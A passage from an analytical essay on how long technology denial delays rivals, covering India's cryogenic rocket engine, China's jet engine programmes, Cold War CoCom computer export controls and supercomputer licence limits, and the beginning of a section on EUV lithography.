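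The highest estimate of the added delay, 18 years, assumes that the GSLV would have flown in early 1996, as ISRO planned in 1991. But the first flights would have used Soviet-built stages, and some of the rocket's problems were in other stages. By January 2014 the GSLV had flown seven times, with only two complete successes. Even with finished Russian engines, it first flew in 2001, five years later than planned. If an Indian-built stage could not have flown before then, denial added at most about 13 years, or about ten after allowing a few years for Indian firms to absorb the technology. The renegotiation may have postponed the 2001 flight, which would raise the estimate.

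Those estimates compare what happened with what would have happened if Russia had honoured the contract. If the Soviet Union had never offered the engine, ISRO might have gone ahead with its own 12-tonne stage in 1991. Instead it waited for foreign technology and started its project more than three years later. Compared with starting in 1991, the offer and its withdrawal delayed India by about three years, and ISRO needed the nearly 20 years from April 1994 to January 2014 to learn to build the engine.

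## Jet engines: engineering studies of imitation

India took nearly 20 years to learn to build one rocket engine. China has spent longer on engines for its fighter aircraft, even though foreign suppliers sold it finished engines, factory equipment and, in one case, a production licence. The Aviationist's *China's J-20A Prototype Captured in First Clear Image with WS-15 Engine* (2024) lists only four countries as having fully mastered the whole range of civil and military jet engines: the United States, Britain, France and Russia. Because China could legally buy so much, its record helps show how much of a long delay comes from the difficulty of the task.

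### Why owning an engine does not teach anyone to make it

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor. Fighters use turbofans, in which a fan also pushes some air around the hot core. Hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size, so designers run the gas hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. Aakash's *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* describes a blade that sits in gas hotter than lava while spinning faster than a Formula One engine at its limit.

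Turbine blades survive the heat because cooler air from the compressor flows through channels inside them and out through small holes, forming a protective film over the surface. Manufacturers also cast the best blades as single crystals, since hot metal under load tends to stretch and crack where crystals meet. A rival who buys an engine can cut a blade open, measure the holes and analyse the alloy, but will not learn from it how the foundry kept impurities out of the casting or how many bad blades it threw away.

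Small errors can ruin an engine. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli, cites an engineering finding that changing the gap between a rotating part and its surroundings by a tenth of a millimetre can affect the whole system. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that impurities in a blade, or cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter, can cause a catastrophe.

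Many engine faults appear only after long running, so engineers have to run an engine for hundreds or thousands of hours, take it apart, change something and run it again. ISIC Japan's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) reports that Chinese laboratory researchers working on one engine technology acknowledged that they needed more tests to build up enough data. A stolen drawing does not remove the need for this testing, because it shows the final dimensions but not the failures that led to them.

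Much of the important knowledge is therefore engineers' know-how, and even a country that has it can lose it. The Gillis give the example of Fogbank, the codename for a material the United States needed to refurbish its nuclear warheads. It had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Although no foreign government was withholding anything, the United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to make it again.

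The Gillis argue that know-how has become a much bigger obstacle to imitation over the past 150 years because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and each added part can clash with many others. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable model within a year of starting to make aircraft engines. The Gillis say that since the Second World War, makers of military engines have needed machine tools more precise than any commercial company has.

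An imitator needs an industry advanced enough to use foreign designs and the know-how behind them. The Gillis say rising complexity has made both harder to get. Spies are also less useful than they were. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, but more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a defector could now supply only a fraction of what a rival needs.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

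The Gillis tested their argument by comparing two attempts at imitation. In the naval race of 1890 to 1915 Germany copied the British battleship Dreadnought, and from the 1990s China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. They chose China because it should have had an easier time than Germany. Its economy and military budget grew far faster, and it had much more access to foreign technology.

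HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, carried only big guns, used steam turbines and made older battleships obsolete. Germany copied the ship in three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience building advanced warships and its navy chief, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines. By 1910 or 1911 even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, according to the Gillis, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

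China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. Meanwhile, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. The Gillis still judge the J-20 inferior to the F-22, which entered service in 2005 after about 20 years of development. They mainly fault the J-20's engines, but also features that make it easier to see on radar.

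From 2010 to 2015 China spent about $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft. Early J-20s flew on Russian engines and later ones on an older Chinese type, and neither allowed supercruise, which is sustained supersonic flight without burning extra fuel in the exhaust. The engine China intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later an anonymous source said engineers still had not found the main cause. At one point the Chinese engines in the J-11, a copy of Russia's Su-27 fighter, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian original.

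The engine evidence is the strongest part of the Chinese case. The Gillis had little information about the J-20's radar and software, so they inferred weaknesses from reported trouble with its flight controls. Unlike the battleships, the J-20 and F-22 have never met in combat. The Gillis also understate how much copying saved. They say the J-20 was only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper than the F-22, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million against $143 million, make it 16 to 30 per cent cheaper.

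Germany and China also differed in much more than the complexity of what they copied. German industry was already among the best in the world, and by the Gillis' own account six inches of Krupp's armour plate stopped shells about as well as eight inches of the British kind. China in 1991 was a poor country whose aircraft factories had experience only with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It might have struggled to copy any advanced machine, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

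Their example of Japan partly answers this. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much. A small production run can raise the price of any aircraft, so the lack of improvement is better evidence than the cost.

### The dispute over the Gillis' argument

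The Gillis criticised scholars including Michael Horowitz, who had written that copying specific technologies is not difficult and had warned that growing overlap with commercial industry could let armed forces quickly reverse engineer foreign systems. In *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), he and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article and the Gillis replied.

Horowitz and the Gillis disagree about how much commercial industry helps a country copy weapons. The Gillis say that military production has become so specialised that civilian factories help little. Engines only partly fit this claim. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues at CSIS, a Washington think tank, report in *Powering Proliferation* that Rolls-Royce earned about 2.5 times as much from commercial engines as from military ones in 2021, and that commercial business helps the French maker Safran develop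 new technology. Skills carry over between commercial and military engines, but this mostly helps companies that already sell airliner engines, and China had no such company.

Robert Farley, another political scientist, objected that Dreadnought, unlike the F-22, had mostly combined existing technologies in a new way. If he is right, Dreadnought would have been easier to copy whenever it was built. The Gillis took up this point in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), published in The Diplomat. Farley also noted that China had got further with stealth than any country except the United States. In a second article for The Diplomat, the Gillis accepted that this was impressive but said that coming second might mean little, because tiny defects can make a stealth aircraft visible. They pointed out that no other country had yet matched the American aircraft, although a Soviet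 physicist had published the relevant theory in 1962.

Farley's objection about export controls matters most for judging whether denial works. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019), he argued that export controls stop private firms and third countries from voluntarily passing on technology, and that intellectual property law probably slows China as well. The Gillis attribute China's slow progress to complexity, but if Farley is right, laws that kept Chinese engineers away from people who could have taught them caused some of the delay.

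### China's engines

China's oldest attempt at a modern fighter engine began in 1976, when Rolls-Royce openly sold China the rights and machinery to make the Spey, a British turbofan. Holderness and colleagues write that observers expected Chinese production to start in about 10 years, but it took about 30. They also write that the line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013, 37 years after the sale. The 30-year and 37-year figures probably refer to different stages.

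Western governments restricted arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, although Britain interpreted the embargo loosely enough for Rolls-Royce to keep exporting its Spey engine for a time. China turned to Russia, which needed money, and the two countries signed a cooperation agreement in 1992. Russia let China build the Su-27, supplied whole assembly lines and sent engineers to advise in Chinese factories. China also bought the Su-27's engine, the AL-31F, receiving four in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011.

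Chinese engineers reverse engineered the Su-27's technology to make the WS-10. Mauro Gilli says that China has been working on engines of this type since the 1980s. According to an article on the website Land Survival, a weak but specific source, the WS-10 entered meaningful service only in the early 2010s and became reliable enough for single-engine fighters near the end of that decade. Single-engine fighters are a demanding test because they have no second engine if the first fails.

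The WS-10 eventually replaced the Russian engines. In November 2022 Chinese television showed a J-15 naval fighter apparently fitted with two WS-10s (Kadidal and Narayanan, *China's J-15 naval jet appears with indigenous WS-10 engines*). By September 2024 Chinese engines powered all of China's main front-line combat types, according to TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China's J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines*. Larger aircraft depended on Russian engines for longer. Janes describes the WS-20 as a Chinese engine intended to improve on the Russian engines of the Y-20A transport.

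China always intended the J-20 to use the WS-15 engine, whose development began in the 1990s. In early 2022, a J-20 flew with a WS-15 in place of one of its two usual engines, and in June 2023 a J-20 reportedly flew with two. TWZ reports that WS-15 prototypes produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, slightly more than the F-22's engine.

It took several more years to get from a working WS-15 to a production line. The engine's maker announced in March 2023 that serial production had begun, according to Defense Magazine's *Chinese J-20 Stealth Fighter Completes Key WS-15 Engine Flight*. *Китай направи пробив*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud that cites Military Watch Magazine, reports that the first production J-20 with two WS-15s flew on 27 December 2025, 33 months after that announcement. It also reports that a main problem late in development was maintaining the quality of the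 single-crystal blades and turbine disks in mass production.

In January 2026 the J-20's manufacturer published pictures of a new aircraft whose exhausts looked like those of the WS-15 engine, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines to challenge* (2026). The EurAsian Times (2026) reported that at least three such aircraft were being tested before delivery. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* describes the J-20 as entering service with the WS-15 in 2026 but says its reliability is still unproven. Two Chinese analysts, Song Zhongping and Fu Qianshao, warned that fitting such a powerful engine takes years of testing, according to Il Giornale's *Ecco il "nuovo cuore" dei caccia cinesi*.

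| Engine | Start | Earlier milestone | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WS-9 (licensed Spey) | 1976 | production starts, about 2006 (30 years) | line makes homegrown engines, 2013 (37 years) |
| WS-10 | 1980s | meaningful service, early 2010s (about 25 years) | reliable enough for single-engine fighters, about 2019 (about 35 years) |
| WS-15 | mid to late 1990s | first flight on a J-20, 2022 (about 25 years) | first production J-20 flies with two, December 2025 (27 to 30 years) |

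The WS-10 first ran or flew in tests before it entered service, so it took less than 25 years to reach a first demonstration. Its start date is also debatable. If we count from the 1992 agreement with Russia, when Chinese engineers gained access to the Su-27, its two totals fall to about 20 and 27 years. Nobody can yet give a date for dependable production of the WS-15.

These figures are programme times, but the lead was also long. The F-22 entered service with its intended engine in 2005, about 21 years before the J-20 began to do so in 2026. If we count from when each aircraft entered service with any engine, the lead was 12 years. Holderness and colleagues say that Chinese engines have historically lagged Western ones by about 30 years, and that the best Chinese engines last only a quarter as long. The gap in thrust has narrowed since their paper because the WS-15 has entered production,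 but thrust is a poor guide to how long an engine lasts.

The Gillis wrote in 2019 that the WS-15 might not be powerful enough to make the J-20 a good fighter, and its reported thrust suggests that this worry was misplaced. They also said that China could catch up, but not cheaply or quickly, which fits the nearly 30 years of work on the engine.

Airliner engines are an unfinished case. China's C919 airliner uses engines from CFM, a joint venture between Safran and the American company GE Aerospace. In 2025 the United States suspended exports of engine technology for the C919, then lifted the suspension within weeks. China's intended replacement for the CFM engine, the CJ-1000A, was still in testing at the time. Aakash argues that China's usual advantages in capital and speed don't help it with airliner engines, because customers want reliability over many years, each round of improvement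 is slow, and regulators around the world have to approve every finished product.

### How much of the delay came from denial

After the Second World War, Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied the Nene within a few years, and the copy powered the MiG-15, which fought American jets over Korea. Rolls-Royce later sold the Spey engine to China, which needed about 30 years to put it into production. Both sales were legal, so technology denial cannot explain why China took so much longer.

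The Gillis would point out that the Spey was a more complex engine. But the Soviet Union had also built large numbers of aircraft engines during the war, whereas China in 1976 was just emerging from the Cultural Revolution. Because the two sales differed in both engine and buyer, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more, but it does show that permission to copy an engine is not enough to reproduce it.

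The Spey also gives a rough yardstick for the WS-10. China took 30 to 37 years to master the Spey with a licence and the maker's machinery, and about 25 to 35 years to master the WS-10, which it had to develop by reverse engineering. On this crude comparison, denial added no measurable delay.

The comparison probably makes denial look weaker than it was. Chinese engineers had learned from the Spey and from Russian advisers by the time they finished the WS-10. China could also keep importing Speys, so it had little reason to hurry, and a more determined buyer might have mastered the licensed engine sooner. The open transfer took three times as long as the 10 years originally forecast, so it is hard to believe that denial added 15 to 25 years to the WS-10's programme, as using that forecast as the baseline would imply.

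China also went only a short time without a major supplier. Western governments imposed their embargo in 1989, and by 1992 Russia had agreed to help. The Soviet Union had refused to sell China weapons for decades before that, but Rolls-Royce had already sold China the Spey engine. So most of the delay probably came from the difficulty of developing the engines. Denial may have added a few years, but the programmes' start dates are too vague to say how many.

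But every supplier still kept its best engines from China, along with most of the people who knew how to make them. By the Gillis' own reasoning, withholding those people may delay a rival most, because know-how passes mainly between people who work together. Holderness and colleagues describe how a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, targeted experts at Western aerospace companies to get manufacturing data and to have them speak to Chinese engineers. The United States and some allies have also begun to limit access to certain university programmes for students who might take know-how home. No estimate exists of how many years China would have saved by working openly with foreign experts.

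Western suppliers did not deny China the machine tools it needed. Chinese factories shape engine parts on five-axis and seven-axis machines, which can cut complicated curved surfaces, and they buy the most complex ones from German, Japanese, Italian and probably Korean firms. Chipmakers similarly depend on foreign lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. Losing such tools might hurt even a country that has long mastered jet engines. Russia imported 80 to 90 per cent of its machine tools from 2009 to 2019, and Holderness and colleagues expect its engine production to wither under sanctions unless it finds another source. Because China could keep buying machine tools, its record does not show how much longer its engines would have taken if the toolmakers had refused to sell.

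## Computers, supercomputers and satellites: licence, performance and market records

CoCom, the Western export-control committee, tried to stop the Soviet Union from getting the kind of advanced machine tools that China's engine factories later bought openly from Germany and Japan. Its members also restricted computers, telecommunications equipment and chipmaking machinery. The record is most detailed for computers, because American officials had to state how fast a machine could be before its seller needed a licence. They raised that limit repeatedly, and each change shows which computers they thought they could still withhold.

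### How CoCom controlled computers

Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sale to a Communist country needed explicit approval from the US Commerce Department, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government. A CoCom member could request an exception to sell a listed item by arguing that it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that there were thousands of these exceptions every year during the détente of the 1970s.

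The rules also changed with the political climate. The Ford administration let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell several of its Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled sales of powerful machines in response to Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan. Because the chance of approval depended on the year as well as the machine, the computer embargo has no single duration.

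Personal computers made the old system unworkable. By the mid-1980s manufacturers around the world were producing them by the million and selling them through countless shops. The Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models, including IBM's PC-XT, in January 1985. The Defense Department still wanted controls on personal computers, although The Economist observed that anyone could buy one in a thousand places.

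### How far behind Soviet microchips were

American officials' estimates of the Soviet lag in electronics differ by more than the length of many programmes. Lind and Mastanduno report the first three estimates in this table, and Merton cites the CIA's figure from 1986.

| Period | Estimated American lead | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years in microelectronics | Defense Department, looking back from the 1980s |
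| 1978 | 2 to 5 years in electronics | Maurice Mountain, who directed the department's export controls |
| Mid-1980s | 4 to 6 years in microelectronics | Defense Department |
| 1986 | 8 to 9 years in the semiconductor industry | CIA |

The Defense Department relied on the Farewell documents, which leaked from the KGB directorate that collected foreign technology. It concluded that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead by about six years in a decade. To do that, Soviet chipmakers would have had to cover about 16 years of American progress in 10, which is hard to believe when the CIA still placed them eight or nine years behind.

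Both estimates could be right if the department meant the best chips that Soviet weapons-makers could obtain and the CIA meant the industry as a whole. The CIA said in 1982 that weak enforcement was helping the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits, which fits this reading. But the department was pressing for tighter controls in the 1980s, so it had a reason to make leaks look damaging.

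Mountain had a stake in his estimate too, because he ran the controls. He said only that the controls had contributed to the lead, so his estimate of two to five years does not measure how much delay they added.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) report in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* that the Soviet gap in advanced technology never closed, even though the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and did not tighten them again for about ten years. They attribute the gap more to weak research institutions and dependence on imported products than to the controls, and report that studies looking for a large effect of American controls found no substantial evidence of one. The steady gap suggests that the controls had little effect, but it does not rule out a larger one, because factories might need more than a decade to make use of easier access.

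### Leaks, quarrels and the Toshiba case

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom and apply them to current US controls on chip sales to China. Control lists tend to grow, a determined buyer gets much of what it wants, and enforcement causes conflict among the suppliers.

There was a good argument for expanding the lists. In 1976 the Bucy Report, by a Pentagon task force, recommended controlling the know-how for designing and making products instead of concentrating on the products themselves. The record of jet engines suggests that know-how was the right thing to protect. But know-how is useful to both civilian and military factories, and the Pentagon's resulting list covered 15 broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. The report also argued for controls on widely used commercial computers, on the grounds that they would prepare Soviet society to exploit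 advanced technology.

To get round the lists, the KGB had about 1,000 officers worldwide collecting technology by the early 1980s. Some 60 of them worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 from the embassy in Tokyo. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. That figure covers only the technology the Soviets obtained. Calculating how leaky the embargo was would also require knowing how often their collectors failed.

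The best-known leak came from companies in two CoCom countries. In 1987, American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had quieter propellers than Soviet industry had previously been able to make. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which ended up at a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

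Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add that Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's registered the machines as an older type that CoCom did not control. The suppliers also updated and adjusted the software at the shipyard between 1982 and 1984. Neither account estimates how many years the sale saved.

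The United States responded by sanctioning the Norwegian company and banning imports of Toshiba products. According to Galeev and Sastry, this was the only evasion case that provoked a strong American reaction, partly because officials were already worried about Japanese competition.

Disputes among the suppliers could be just as damaging. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their firms to ignore the order and honour their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union. Because the pipeline was not a military technology, the dispute is better evidence against extending a supplier cartel to other purposes than against CoCom's original aim.

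### The case that CoCom worked

Galeev and Sastry describe many of the same failures, yet conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) say that CoCom's impact became clear when the Eastern bloc's collapse exposed its poor technology. But we would expect a badly run economy to have poor technology even without an embargo.

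Goodman and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They call the computer controls effective "beyond reasonable expectations" because there were few known cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western high-performance computer. Galeev and Sastry count more cases, including a diversion of VAX computers in 1983, but a VAX was much less powerful than the leading supercomputers of its day. Completely successful secret purchases would also be missing from the known cases. Still, CoCom plausibly did better with supercomputers than with chips, because a supercomputer was a large, expensive machine from one of a few manufacturers, and each sale attracted attention.

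Soviet use of the technology obtained points to causes inside the country. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer, and that ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, reports that managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say which way to turn the valve and how many times.

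Hanson nevertheless judged that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The two explanations are compatible, because factories that struggled to copy foreign machines had more need to import them, so an embargo would hurt such an economy more than a capable one. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno said that short, disciplined control lists were worth the effort but could contribute only modestly to staying ahead. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which puts the lag in chips at roughly four to nine years by the mid-1980s but gives no reliable figure for how much of it CoCom caused.

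### A licence threshold that ordinary chips overtook

Japanese companies began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, so the United States could no longer control the market alone. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales. They began with a list of about ten machines, but computers improved quickly, and several European firms outside the agreement seemed ready to enter the market.

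In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware, without running a program on it. Sales of machines above the limit to risky destinations required safeguards, which could include round-the-clock surveillance and software that recorded how the buyer used the machine.

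Washington Monthly reported that by the summer of 1993 manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce computers with Intel's Pentium and Digital's Alpha chips, which would raise performance to 200 MTOPS. That was above the supercomputer limit and 16 times the 12.5 MTOPS at which any computer then needed an export licence. The Clinton administration wanted to raise the supercomputer limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. From 1996 officials set different limits for different groups of countries. The later rows of the table apply to the group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

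| In effect from | Limit without a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| During 2000 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, later 20,000, then 28,000 for all |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the last increase. A popular server with 32 of these chips scored 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the supercomputer limit of 1994.

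Officials who aim to keep a rival a few years behind have to raise the limit as the best machines improve, so a rising limit does not by itself mean that the controls failed. One MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations per second, which makes the limit of 190,000 MTOPS about 0.19 teraflops (trillions of such operations per second). In January 2005 IBM's record-breaking machine ran at 92 teraflops, nearly 500 times as fast, so the rules still covered the very best computers.

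But a buyer could link many smaller machines that needed no licence. In parallel processing, a program divides a calculation among many processors, which work at the same time and exchange results. This works best when the parts of the calculation depend little on one another. A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already linking less powerful American computers in this way.

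The government also struggled to find out who had the machines. Russia evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, and agreed to move them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and the computer went back to the United States the same year. Officials caught both sales, but by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers.

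### What officials could still control

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to choose the limit. They argued that computer controls make sense only if some important military problems need a very fast computer, a hostile country is capable of working on those problems, and suppliers can keep that country from getting such computers.

Their lower bound was the speed of the most powerful computer that nobody could effectively control. To judge whether a machine could be controlled, they considered its size, how many were made, how many companies sold it and through how many channels, and how easily users could add processors. Their upper bound was the speed required by the least demanding of the remaining military problems. Officials could usefully set the limit anywhere between the two.

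In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research problems began at about 7,000. A group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. They expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, so that anyone would soon be able to buy enough computing power for both groups.

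Washington set its civilian limit at 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1998 that the Stanford study had judged it too expensive to control anything slower. The limit was close to the study's forecast for the following year or two, which suggests that officials were trying to get ahead of the market. GAO later complained that officials based increases in the limit on which computers were available, without saying clearly which military uses they still wanted to prevent.

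The same method gives a date when denial ends for each military problem. Better software lowers the computing power a problem needs, while the power anyone can buy keeps rising, and denial ends when the two meet. Engineers designed the F-22 stealth fighter with a Cray computer rated at 958 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, even a Chinese military buyer could import a computer twice as fast without a licence. China's J-20 still entered service 12 years after the F-22, held back more by engines than by computers, so a rival can still face difficulties after controls on one input fail.

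Slower computers can also be good enough if the user has time. In the Stanford study's example of breaking an encryption key within 24 hours, codebreakers with a slower machine still succeed, but perhaps too late for the message to be useful. In a follow-up study with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman and Wolcott concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but few that a hostile country would pursue and that controls would severely delay.

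### India's answer to a refused Cray

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy an American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP, to forecast the weather. C-DAC, the government's computing centre, says in its slide presentation *Supercomputing in India* that the United States refused the sale. India set up C-DAC in 1988 to build its own machine with a peak speed above one gigaflop (a billion operations per second). C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

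On those dates, India took three years to respond to the refusal, or four counting from its 1987 decision to start a national project. The refusal may have been less absolute than C-DAC suggests. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, gave "delays" in getting the Cray as the main motive for the project. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* describes Cray's later sales effort as a "re-entry" into India and mentions an American ban on using Cray computers for space and nuclear research. Such a ban makes most sense if India eventually received a Cray with conditions attached.

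The PARAM reached its target speed, but that is weak evidence that it could replace a Cray. Peak speed is calculated as if every processor were busy all the time. In a weather model, the calculation for one region depends on the regions around it, so processors spend time waiting for each other's results. GAO likewise criticised MTOPS for leaving out the speed of memory and of the connections between processors.

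Customers' choices are better evidence of how the PARAM compared. C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by the time of the Down To Earth article, four of them abroad, so some users found them worth buying. India's nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory built their own supercomputers for strategic work. But C-DAC's executive director, V. P. Bhatkar, questioned whether it was wise to let Cray back into the market, which suggests he feared that customers would prefer Cray's machines.

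India also still depended on foreign chips. The PARAM 8000 used transputers, processors that the British firm Inmos designed to be linked together. According to Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer*, C-DAC typically built its later machines around standard components as well. The American refusal covered the finished computer but not its parts, and a supplier in an allied country sold the most important one.

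Some Chinese institutes bought chips that the United States had barred them from getting. Lind and Mastanduno write that China's National University of Defense Technology got round a ban to obtain Intel's Xeon processors for its supercomputers. The Academy of Engineering Physics, also on the American blacklist, acquired Intel and Nvidia chips that were for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Wall Street Journal reporters found the academy's purchases by reading its research papers. Such papers can show that a laboratory had some of the chips, but not whether it had the thousands that a large supercomputer needs.

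### Satellites and encryption

Market share measures a different effect of controls, the harm they do to the supplier. In an opinion article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy research institute, the technology policy specialist James Lewis argues that American controls have repeatedly created new competitors. Commercial satellites are one of his main examples.

Until 1997 the United States let China launch American-made satellites. Lewis writes that this helped China improve its rockets, but also let dozens of American experts inspect them. After Congress investigated whether two American satellite companies had passed technology to China, the United States blocked such exports. The ban also covered European satellites with American parts. European manufacturers then turned to their own components, with public subsidies, and advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning not subject to American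 arms-export rules (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations).

American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno, who attribute the drop to the restrictions. The comparison is rough because customers order so few satellites that a handful of contracts can change a company's share. European subsidies might also have won some of the business without the restrictions. Still, sellers would have had no reason to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites unless buyers wanted to avoid the American rules.

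A lost market is weak evidence of how much the ban slowed China. Lewis says that such rules did not affect opponents' capabilities, and that China's Long March became one of the world's most successful rockets. But he also says that launching American satellites had helped China improve its rockets, so ending the launches should have removed some of that help. He does not estimate how long China needed to make up for the loss.

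The United States also restricted exports of encryption software until 1999. Lewis says that American companies lost ground to foreign ones during the restrictions, then recovered and came to dominate internet software. Foreign availability explains the controls' failure well, because a programmer anywhere can write encryption software from published mathematics without scarce machines or materials. But Lewis gives no market figures for encryption, and the rapid growth of the internet around 2000 could account for much of the American recovery.

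## Lithography: forecasts about a chokepoint that still holds

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips, whereas programmers anywhere can write encryption software. ASML has never shipped one of these machines to China. The Dutch government blocked the first sale there in 2019 under American pressure. The denial has held for about seven years, and how much longer it will last can only be forecast.

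### Printing with light

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask, a kind of master stencil, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. Physics limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k covers everything else engineers can improve, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25.

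Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The best dry lenses for 193 nm light have a numerical aperture of about 0.93, so the limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93, or 52 nm. Immersion DUV machines add a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer (Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). The water allows a numerical aperture of 1.35, which lowers the limit to 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but their 13.5 nm light still lowers the limit to about 10 nm.

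Chipmakers name each generation of chips with a number, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, that no longer matches the size of any particular part of the chip. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, lists immersion DUV as suitable for the 45 nm to 7 nm generations and EUV for the 16 nm to 3 nm generations.

Chipmakers get below the 36 nm limit without EUV by using multiple patterning, which builds one fine pattern in several coarser steps. Two interleaved sets of lines halve the spacing, and four sets cut it to a quarter. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes 7 nm chips this way on ASML's immersion machines.

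Every extra step in multiple patterning costs money and can go out of alignment. TrendForce cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50 per cent more than those of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. Industry insiders put the share of usable chips, or yield, at about 40 per cent instead of the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If both figures applied to the same wafers, each usable chip would cost three times as much. A government that badly wants the chips can pay that, so multiple patterning weakens the EUV chokepoint without removing it.

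### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

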